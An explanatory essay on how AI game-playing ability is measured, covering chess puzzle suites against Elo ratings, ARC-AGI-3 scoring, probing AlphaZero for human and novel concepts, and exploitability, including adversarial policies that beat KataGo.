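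The conversion from scores to ratings also had a ceiling. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec used a table that converts every score from 17 to 24 into a rating of "2400+". By Marsland's count, nine of the 21 programs were already in that band.

People who compile tests tend to run short of difficult items. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests a network from Leela on puzzles that require checkmate in one to five moves. The test has 20,000 positions for each length from one to four moves, but 5,000 for mate in five because fewer such puzzles were available.

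### Puzzle scores beside Elo ratings

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, offers a good check on how closely puzzle scores follow playing strength. The researchers trained three transformers, a type of neural network, to predict Stockfish's evaluations, then compared them with established engines. Each pair of players played 400 games, and every player attempted 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which rates each puzzle's difficulty by how often people solve it. Players got credit for a puzzle only if they found every move of the solution.

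In the table, "policy" means the player chose the move the network gave the highest probability, and "value" means it chose the move leading to the position the network rated best. AlphaZero and Leela learned by self-play.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
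| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The eleven players make 55 pairs, and in 51 of them the player with the higher Elo rating also solved more puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues likewise conclude that puzzle accuracy correlates well with playing strength. The puzzles alone would have been enough to rank these players roughly, without the 22,000 games.

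Puzzle accuracy reaches a ceiling at the bottom of the table. AlphaZero's two search-free versions differ by 215 Elo points and 26 percentage points of puzzle accuracy, while the two versions of Stockfish differ by 224 Elo points but only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The strongest engines still differ by about 200 Elo points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the table's. Game results also separate players less clearly at this level because, as Silver and colleagues point out, frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess.

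In all four pairs that the puzzles ranked in the wrong order, the undervalued player had learned by self-play. Leela's policy network is 267 Elo points above the smallest transformer, enough to score about 82% against it, yet it solved slightly fewer puzzles. Leela with search is 147 points above the faster Stockfish but missed about 40 of the 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish missed about 20. That difference is probably not due to chance.

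Self-play may have taught these systems something that puzzles fail to measure, since puzzles mostly reward sharp tactics and much of a game consists of quieter decisions. But the transformers also had two handicaps that lowered their Elo ratings without affecting their puzzle scores. Their input was only the current position, so they couldn't detect when a repetition was about to produce a draw. They also sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions, because they rated several winning moves as equally good. Ruoss and colleagues added partial fixes for both problems, and they warn that comparisons between such different engines come with many caveats. Neither handicap applies to Stockfish, though Lichess uses Stockfish to find its puzzle solutions, which may give Stockfish a small advantage.

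Kai Laskos, a contributor to a computer chess forum, offers some independent support for the idea that puzzles overweight tactics. He notes that suites of tactical puzzles favour the "tactical" settings of the engine Houdini, which aren't its best settings for games. He found that the Strategic Test Suite predicted ratings better.

That suite had looked too easy when it came out. Two engines solved 90 or 91 of the first 100 positions with a minute for each, and swami replied that he had designed it mainly for engines rated 1500 to 2700. Later testers made it more useful without finding harder positions. Ferdy, in *STS test suite and engine analysis interface*, gave engines about a fifth of a second per position and awarded partial credit for good alternative moves. He then converted the percentage score into a rating with a straight line:

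rating = 44.523 × score − 242.85

Another user tried this on two engines. Nirvana scored 73.1%, for an estimated rating of 3012, and its actual rating was 3029. Stockfish 6 scored 80.6%, for an estimate of 3345 against an actual 3314. Both estimates are close, but this is a test of only two engines. The highest possible estimate is 4209, for a perfect score.

The older suites have similar successes. Benn and Kopec tested six commercial programs on the 24 Bratko-Kopec positions. Four of them also had ratings on a Swedish list, based on hundreds of games each. The test ranked these four in the same order as the list, apart from a tie, but its absolute ratings were off by as much as 260 points. Marsland mentions Jens Nielsen's broader suite of 145 problems, whose estimates for more than 40 programs correlated remarkably well with other measures.

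These suites worked when the engines differed mainly in how well they did what the items tested, and the items were hard enough to separate them. Both conditions can hold for engines that didn't learn from humans. But a good correlation among engines of one kind doesn't guarantee a fair comparison with another kind, as Leela's policy network illustrates.

### Tasks chosen because people can solve them

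The chess suites omit some difficult positions by accident, but ARC-AGI-3, a test of AI systems in unfamiliar games, deliberately excludes tasks that people can't solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC-AGI series as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test made up of games, or "environments". Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has several levels. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that prior knowledge helps as little as possible. They want to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and specifically the remaining gap between AI and humans.

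Ten members of the public tried each environment. The foundation considered an environment for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter, and returned the others to their developers for changes. The test therefore can't contain a task that only a machine can do. This is reasonable given the test's purpose, because a task that no person can solve can't show where AI still falls short of people. But a high score shows only that a system has caught up with people on tasks that people can do.

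The scoring limits credit in a similar way. The score for each level is (h/a)², where *h* is the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed and *a* is the number the AI used, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1%. An AI that is more efficient than the human can earn at most 115% on a level and at most 100% on a whole environment. (The printed formula applies its cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level, but the text gives 115%.) The cap stops one level from dominating the average if, in the foundation's example, an AI finds a 2-action exploit where the human needed 20 actions. It also means that a much better strategy earns no more than a slightly better one.

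Scoring systems by how many actions they take on first contact also penalises the kind of learning that produced AlphaGo Zero. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, and at that point a win would earn only about 4%. A program that needed a million attempts and then played perfectly would score nothing. The foundation intends this, since it defines intelligence as efficiency in learning rather than the skill a system ends up with. A low score would correctly reflect how inefficiently such a program learned, but it wouldn't show what the program could do after training.

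Scores have risen quickly. The best leading model scored 0.50% at the launch in March 2026. By July the record stood at 30.2%, up from 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports together:

| Harness | Score | What carries over between requests |
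|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | Notes the model chooses to keep |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | The model's reasoning state, with long conversations compacted |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. Both runs used the same model and set of environments, so the 37-point difference comes from the testing conditions, much like the difference between AlphaGo Zero with and without search. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public environments with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The post estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

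These are language models, so their scores aren't evidence about learning from rules alone. The scores do show how quickly systems can approach the maximum on a test limited to human-solvable tasks. At 99.9%, a better system could gain only 0.1 percentage points. The raw action counts contain some information that the score omits. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Reporting how many fewer would extend the scale somewhat, but the test would still contain only levels that people had finished.

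## Looking inside the network for concepts humans have and lack

Researchers who study the inside of a network often begin with a list of labels for human concepts, like the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. AlphaZero suits this kind of study because it trained without human games, so any human concept inside it must have come from self-play.

### How a linear probe works

A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In AlphaZero's chess network, each of the 20 main layers outputs 16,384 activations. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for information spread across many of them.

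A *linear probe* is a simple model that tries to read a named concept from the activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, count as a concept any function that assigns a number to a position. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" is a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. If z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄ are the activations in one layer, the probe's estimate of the concept is

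g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the estimates fit up to 100,000 positions for which they have already calculated the concept. The network itself stays fixed. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. The probe then faces 30,000 new positions. For concepts with a numerical value, its score is

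r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A high score doesn't prove that the network computed the concept. The number of pawns, for instance, is a sum over the squares of the input, so a probe could read it from the input alone. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried each probe on the raw input and on an untrained network with random parameters. If a concept is hard to read from both but easy to read from the trained network, something the network learned has made it easier to read. As a further control, they trained probes to predict random values, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

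### The concepts AlphaZero shares with chess players

Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function that programmers wrote by hand for Stockfish 8. These include material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, space, and the engine's overall score. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in the ChessBase archive.

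Probes could read many of these concepts from the trained network with high, though not perfect, accuracy. For many concepts, the probe scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, then rose quickly. Scores also rose with depth, usually levelling off by the tenth of the 20 layers. The fuller preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

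McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate *v* from concepts alone, to see which ones were related to its judgement of a position. When they used only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece, the weights after 128,000 training steps implied piece values close to the ones beginners learn. When they used broader concepts, material and space began to predict *v* at step 2,000. King safety, mobility and threats began to predict it only after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from about step 32,000.

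Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, investigated the same question by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before he had seen the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the version from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier version's crude understanding of what pieces are worth. Between the versions from steps 32,000 and 64,000, he thought the main difference was in king safety. This order, with piece values before king safety, matches the one from the value estimates, so the probes were evidently measuring something that affects play.

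Human concept labels therefore work well for detecting knowledge that people and AlphaZero share. This is useful to know because a self-taught network might have represented chess in a way unrelated to ours.

### What a list of human concepts leaves out

If most scores level off by the tenth layer, it isn't clear what the other ten layers do. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these layers are either selecting a move or "computing features outside our concept set". To look for such features, the researchers also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations down into recurring patterns without using any concept names. The researchers could interpret some of the patterns, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

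An unexplained pattern could be an idea no human has had, an ordinary idea that nobody put on the list, or an intermediate step in choosing a move. Probes can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a probe needs examples labeled with the concept's value, and somebody has to define the concept before anyone can calculate that value. Adding more human concepts would explain more of the network, but it would not identify concepts that people have never thought of.

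A low score for a concept that is on the list can also mislead. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network, then harder. This later decline could have happened without AlphaZero getting worse at recognizing threats. It may have developed a better concept of a threat than Stockfish 8 had, or kept the same concept in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

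A high probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last of its main layers. The imbalance score also contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's value estimate. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

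Sometimes a probe appears wrong because the label it is tested against is incomplete. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore an imminent capture because the engine's search will play it out. AlphaZero searches differently, so the researchers think its network has to look ahead a little by itself. If so, some of the probe's largest "errors" occurred because the network took account of something the label omits.

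The positions also all came from games between people. This was deliberate, because with a fixed set of positions, any change in a probe's score during training must come from the network. But using human games means that a concept AlphaZero uses mainly in positions people avoid would hardly show up.

### Searching without a list

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Several of them had worked on the probing study. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a player can use, and they assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction is a list of weights, like a probe's, but they fit the weights to AlphaZero's own preferences between lines of play instead of to labels supplied by people.

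The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They took positions from AlphaZero's games for which the two versions' networks preferred different moves. Choosing a good move in these positions probably requires something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, the tree search produces one line of play that AlphaZero chooses and many that it rejects. The researchers recorded the activations after each move of the chosen line and of a rejected one. They assumed that AlphaZero chooses a line because it contains more of some concept, such as piece activity, or less of one, since the plan may be to prevent something. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary.

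They then looked for the simplest list of weights **v** that separates the two lines:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen line and the rejected one, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Minimising this sum sets most of the weights to zero. (A list consisting entirely of zeros would satisfy the conditions as printed, so a working version has to require some minimum gap between the two sides.)

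A made-up network with three activations illustrates this. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives 0, 2 and −3 at one step and 1, 2 and 1 at another. The weighted sum of these differences must be at least 1 at both steps. The solution with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, gives the second activation a weight of 1/2 and the others 0. A weight of −1/3 on the third activation alone would be smaller, but it meets the requirement only at the first step. Each added comparison rules out more explanations, so Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with lines that branch off from it after one or more moves.

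Once they had a direction, they looked for other positions where it separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes and use them as puzzles about the concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### The teachability filter

The search for directions produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that applied to only one position. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn each candidate.

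For each concept, the student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two versions agreed on the best move in the others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% limit on the student's initial agreement.

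Students learned to solve a concept's puzzles faster by training on other puzzles for the same concept, called prototypes, than by training on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they matched the final version as often as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But training on prototypes also improved their results on *random* positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes seem to have been better training material for chess in general, so only part of the improvement can be due to a particular concept.

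The published learning curves used a student from step 16,000. In the training run that Kramnik studied, the version from that step still valued the pieces only crudely. If Schut and colleagues' student was similar, much of what it learned may have been basic chess. Passing the filter shows that a set of puzzles contains something learnable that an early version of AlphaZero lacked, but people may already know it.

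### The novelty filter

Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between grandmasters. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and put the activations in two tables, one for each set of games, with one row per position. Then they calculated each table's *rank*, the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. If a network had three activations and the third was always the sum of the other two, its table would have a rank of only 2, because the third column adds no new information.

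| Where in the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last main layer | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, which produces move probabilities | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games in layer 19, by 412 directions or about 5%, and in layer 23, by about 3.5%. In two much smaller layers between them, the ranks are equal or differ by 2. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough indication of the number of concepts, so they searched for new ones in layers 19 and 23.

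They then gave each concept a novelty score. A mathematical procedure called singular value decomposition turns each table into a series of basic directions, **u**₁, **u**₂ and so on, ordered by how much of the variation they account for. The score compares how well the first *k* directions from each set of games can reproduce the concept **v**:

novelty = min over β of ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢ(human)‖² − min over γ of ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

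Both sums run from *i* = 1 to *k*, and β and γ are the coefficients that give the best fit. Novelty is the error when we rebuild the concept from human games minus the error when we rebuild it from AlphaZero's games.

Suppose a concept in the three-activation network is the direction (2, 1, 2), and *k* is 2. Suppose also that the first two human directions cover the first and second activations, while AlphaZero's first two directions cover the first and third. The human directions miss the final 2, so their error is 2² = 4. AlphaZero's directions miss the 1, so their error is 1² = 1. The concept's novelty is 4 − 1 = 3.

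Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive at every value of *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### What "novel" means here

A rank difference of 5% could arise without any new chess ideas. AlphaZero's network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may make finer distinctions among the positions it trained on. Researchers could check this by running both sets of games through a network trained on human games. If the human games then had the higher rank, each network's familiarity with its own training games would probably explain the difference.

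Schut and colleagues rejected the possibility that AlphaZero's games are more varied to begin with, because the input ranks are almost equal, at 728 and 730. But both ranks look close to a ceiling. A chessboard allows 736 combinations of a piece and a square: five kinds of piece in two colours on 64 squares, plus pawns in two colours on 48. So nearly every piece probably turns up on nearly every square in both samples. (The highest possible input rank is larger because the input also has room for seven earlier positions.) Two sets of games could have the same input rank and still differ a lot in how they combine the pieces.

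The sample size may also have affected the rank. The researchers used 17,184 positions because that exceeds the number of activations in any layer, and they took this to mean that the sample size wouldn't affect the rank. Using that many positions does keep the sample size from capping the rank, but a feature that appears in only one human position in 50,000 would still have a 71% chance of being absent from the sample. A larger sample of human games might therefore have a higher rank.

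The novelty score has a related weakness, because a direction missing from the first *k* human directions can still appear further down the order. In the example, human games might also vary along the third activation, but less than along the first two. The researchers also found the concepts in AlphaZero's games, so it isn't surprising if AlphaZero's games reproduce them better. A useful check would be to put concepts that everyone agrees are human through the same filter and count how many come out as "novel".

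Even a perfect version of the score would measure only what grandmasters play, and they may know an idea but rarely use it because they distrust it or because opponents don't allow it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, since any new concept will resemble known ones, especially once someone describes it in words. They chose a numerical measure to avoid this problem, and argue that a familiar idea can still be new when it applies to an unfamiliar kind of position.

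In one of their puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but strong players don't normally combine them like this. Whether the combination is a new concept or a very good use of old ones is partly a matter of definition.

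### Four grandmasters

To find out whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players what the concepts were. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. According to the paper, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which seems to count the repeated ones twice.

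| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9.) Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

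The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. They may have calculated theirs differently. A standard error of at least 0.32 would put the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement, though much weaker.

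The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the researchers describe no control group. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned that these puzzles tend to have strange-looking solutions and started trying unusual moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but reply that players of this standard look for non-obvious ideas all the time, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players had just missed AlphaZero's move in three puzzles out of four, so a hint could still have helped them a lot.

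Schut and colleagues used a suitable control earlier in their study, when they trained some student networks on random positions. The equivalent here would be a group of grandmasters who study AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions and then take the same final test. Such a group would be hard to recruit because very few people play at this level. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger one.

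### AlphaZero as the answer key

The study counted a puzzle as solved when a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so it scored humans on agreement with a machine instead of the other way around. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative got no credit.

McGrath and colleagues' results show that this can happen. They trained AlphaZero four times and compared the probabilities the networks gave to moves in an early position of the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Black has two replies there that many players consider equally good. One network gave the first reply a probability of 92.8% and the second 2.0%, while another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. The solution to a puzzle based on this position would depend on which network was used to produce the answer key.

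The grandmasters' puzzles are probably less arbitrary than AlphaZero's opening preferences, because their solutions came from the full search rather than the network alone, and the method leaves out lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. In one published example, Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero's move begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Most players would attack the weakened king, but AlphaZero brings the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board.

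If AlphaZero's moves really are better in most of these puzzles, the most informative result for anyone who writes tests is that some of the best players in the world, working carefully, found only 13 of the 52 moves before the teaching. This result doesn't depend on the novelty score or on what the players learned afterwards. An examiner of the same strength would probably have given many of these positions the wrong answer, or never thought to include them. But the researchers selected the positions for being difficult, so we can't use the result to estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary test.

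The journal version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, preprint 2023) includes every puzzle the grandmasters saw. Other researchers could therefore use a strong engine to play out each position from AlphaZero's move and from an alternative, and check whether AlphaZero's is better. The rest of the study is harder to repeat because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, though the open-source engine Leela would be the obvious substitute. Schut and colleagues also withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't find out how many of the answers counted as wrong were as good as AlphaZero's.

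## Measuring ability by play against humans and fixed opponents

A match needs no human answer key, but someone still has to choose the opponents, and the result only shows how the system did against them.

### When the opponent always loses

In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. Master's chance was therefore probably at least 95%, which means a lead of at least about 500 Elo points. The games can't show how much larger the lead was. A lead of 1,000 points would produce a 60–0 score about 83% of the time, and a lead of 2,000 points would do so almost every time.

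AlphaGo Zero is rated 327 points above Master, but games against people would hardly have revealed the difference. Suppose Master beats a professional 99% of the time. AlphaGo Zero would then win about 99.85% of the time. If each program played 60 games against professionals, there would be an even chance that neither lost a game. This is the same ceiling effect as in the chess puzzles.

Examiners can measure programs stronger than the human players by giving the human an advantage, such as extra stones at the start of a Go game. But the program then starts from positions that never arise in an even game, so a poor result might only reflect its lack of practice in them.

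### Why the AlphaGo ratings needed human games

If games against humans can't show which of the strongest programs is better, the programs have to play each other. This creates a problem Silver and colleagues call self-play bias. They don't explain how it arises, but a likely cause is that each new version learns the particular faults of the versions before it.

Suppose a program goes through five new versions, and each beats its predecessor 76% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points. Ratings based on these games alone would put the last version 1,000 points above the original. If some of those wins came from exploiting faults that human players don't share, the program might have gained only 500 points against people. Including games against humans in the calculation brings the ratings closer to the program's strength against opponents other than its own earlier versions.

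The AlphaGo calculation includes only ten games against humans, of which AlphaGo won nine. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes from games among programs. AlphaGo Zero probably is about that much stronger than AlphaGo Lee, since it won their match 100–0 and had never trained against it. But its rating relative to people assumes that differences in strength add up, so that AlphaGo Zero, which beat the program that beat Lee Sedol, would beat him by even more.

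### An air hockey agent that beats only one opponent

Strength did not add up like this in a study of robot air hockey. The organisers of the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023 supplied a simulated table with two robot arms and a "baseline" player for teams to practise against. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one agent against this baseline alone and a second against a pool of up to 25 opponents. The pool began with the baseline and gained a frozen copy of the learning agent every 1,000 episodes. The two agents had the same design and rewards.

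The self-play agent beat the agent trained only against the baseline by 14.3 to 0.7. Over 20 matches against the baseline itself, the self-play agent won by an average of 6.1 to 0.2, while the other agent beat the baseline by 14.5 to 0.1. Anyone comparing the two agents by their results against the baseline would therefore have picked the one that lost when they played each other.

No single scale of strength fits these scores. The baseline specialist beat the baseline by 14.4 points, and the self-play agent beat the specialist by 13.6. If one scale did fit, the self-play agent would have beaten the baseline by more than either margin, but it won by only 5.9 points.

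The matches against the baseline missed the self-play agent's ability to cope with an unfamiliar opponent, which it showed when it played the specialist. Neither agent had trained against the other. Those matches did correctly show that the self-play agent was worse at running up a score against the baseline. Orsula had hoped that practising inside a learned simulation of the game, as both agents did, would prepare even the specialist for new opponents, and took the specialist's defeat as evidence that it does not. These results are preliminary and come from one agent of each type. A second training run might give different margins, though it would have to go very differently to reverse the specialist's 14-goal defeat.

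### Cyclic strengths and exploitability

Results against a fixed opponent can be misleading, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the baseline always plays rock. A player who always plays paper wins every game against it, while a player who chooses at random wins, draws and loses equally often. The paper player looks better, but loses every game to a player who always plays scissors. No strategy beats the random player on average.

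The rock, paper and scissors players also have *cyclic* strengths, because each always beats one of the others and always loses to the third. If they play each other equally often, an Elo calculation has to give all three the same rating, which predicts 50% for every pairing even though the same player always wins. More games wouldn't help, because a single rating per player can't represent a cycle. To describe these players, we need the full table of who beats whom.

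Another way to measure a player is by how badly it would do against the opponent best suited to beating it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines the *best response* to a strategy as whatever strategy gets the highest expected score against it. The *exploitability* of a pair of strategies is the most that either player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays the same. If neither could gain anything, the exploitability is zero and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

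Suppose two players each choose rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, both average zero. If one of them switched to always playing paper, it would win half of its games and lose a quarter, for an average of +0.25. The exploitability of the pair is 0.25, although neither player would notice the weakness as long as the other kept playing the same way.

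In large games nobody can calculate a best response, so researchers approximate one by holding the system fixed and training a new agent, called an exploiter, against it. The exploiter's success gives only a lower bound on the system's exploitability, because a better exploiter might exist.

### A superhuman player with a 90% loss rate

Bakhtin and colleagues used this approach to test DORA, a program for the board game Diplomacy. Players move armies and fleets to fight for control of Europe, and they all reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other. DORA learned from scratch, without human games.

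In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA played several of the best human players of that variant on a popular website. They could play unlimited practice games against it before the games that counted. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. The researchers then trained an exploiter against DORA, and it won 90.5% of their games. Two copies of DORA would average 50% each, so the exploitability is at least 40 percentage points. Letting DORA also search for good moves during play reduced the exploiter's win rate only to 85.8%.

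This doesn't have to mean that DORA has a glaring flaw. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that superhuman Go programs can differ by more than 1,000 Elo points, even when none trained specifically to beat another. Exploiting a fixed player in Diplomacy is also easier than becoming hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't have to keep its own moves unpredictable. But the games against people gave little sign that an opponent could win nine times in ten, so even the best human players were a poor substitute for an opponent trained to find DORA's weaknesses.

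### How to beat KataGo without playing Go well

In Go, the weakness was easier to understand. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained agents to beat KataGo, which also learned by self-play. Their agents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it is superhuman. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training.

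The best-known version is the cyclic attack, named for the ring of stones it involves. The attacker lets the program form a ring around a group of stones, then surrounds that ring. The program does not detect that its ring is in danger until it is too late to save it.

Human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. People could therefore have exploited this weakness earlier, but KataGo had been public since 2019 without becoming known as a program that people could beat. Ordinary opponents try to play well, which rarely leads to the positions in which KataGo fails. A long record of wins against them shows that a program is strong in the positions that arise in those games, but it is weak evidence about other positions, even ones a person would find simple.

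KataGo couldn't recognise when a ring of stones was in danger, and its match results hid this weakness. This is the opposite of the error in air hockey. The attack may also produce a cycle among three players that no set of ratings could describe. KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally, the attacker beats KataGo, and an amateur who doesn't fall for the trick might well beat the attacker, since it doesn't play Go well.

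The weakness has been hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. Its premise was that Go should be a favourable place to start, because Go programs are already far stronger than people on average, and because one player's loss is always the other's gain, so playing well shouldn't conflict with playing safely. One defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, the type that AlphaGo Zero also uses, with a transformer, in case the way convolutional networks process the board was causing the weakness. All three defended versions were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

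Examiners should probably add ring positions to their test suites now that trained attackers have found the weakness. An examiner who relied on human games would have had little reason to look for it before then.

### Partners who don't know the code

In all the games discussed so far, one side's gain is the other's loss. Self-play can create a new problem when players have to cooperate, because a system that plays only with itself can rely on its partner sharing its conventions.

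Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to play cards in order in five colours, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and learns about their own from a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Three mistakes end the game. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of the kind of convention self-play tends to produce. Two copies of a program might settle on the hint "blue" as a signal to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. This code is efficient, but it doesn't work with a partner who doesn't know it.

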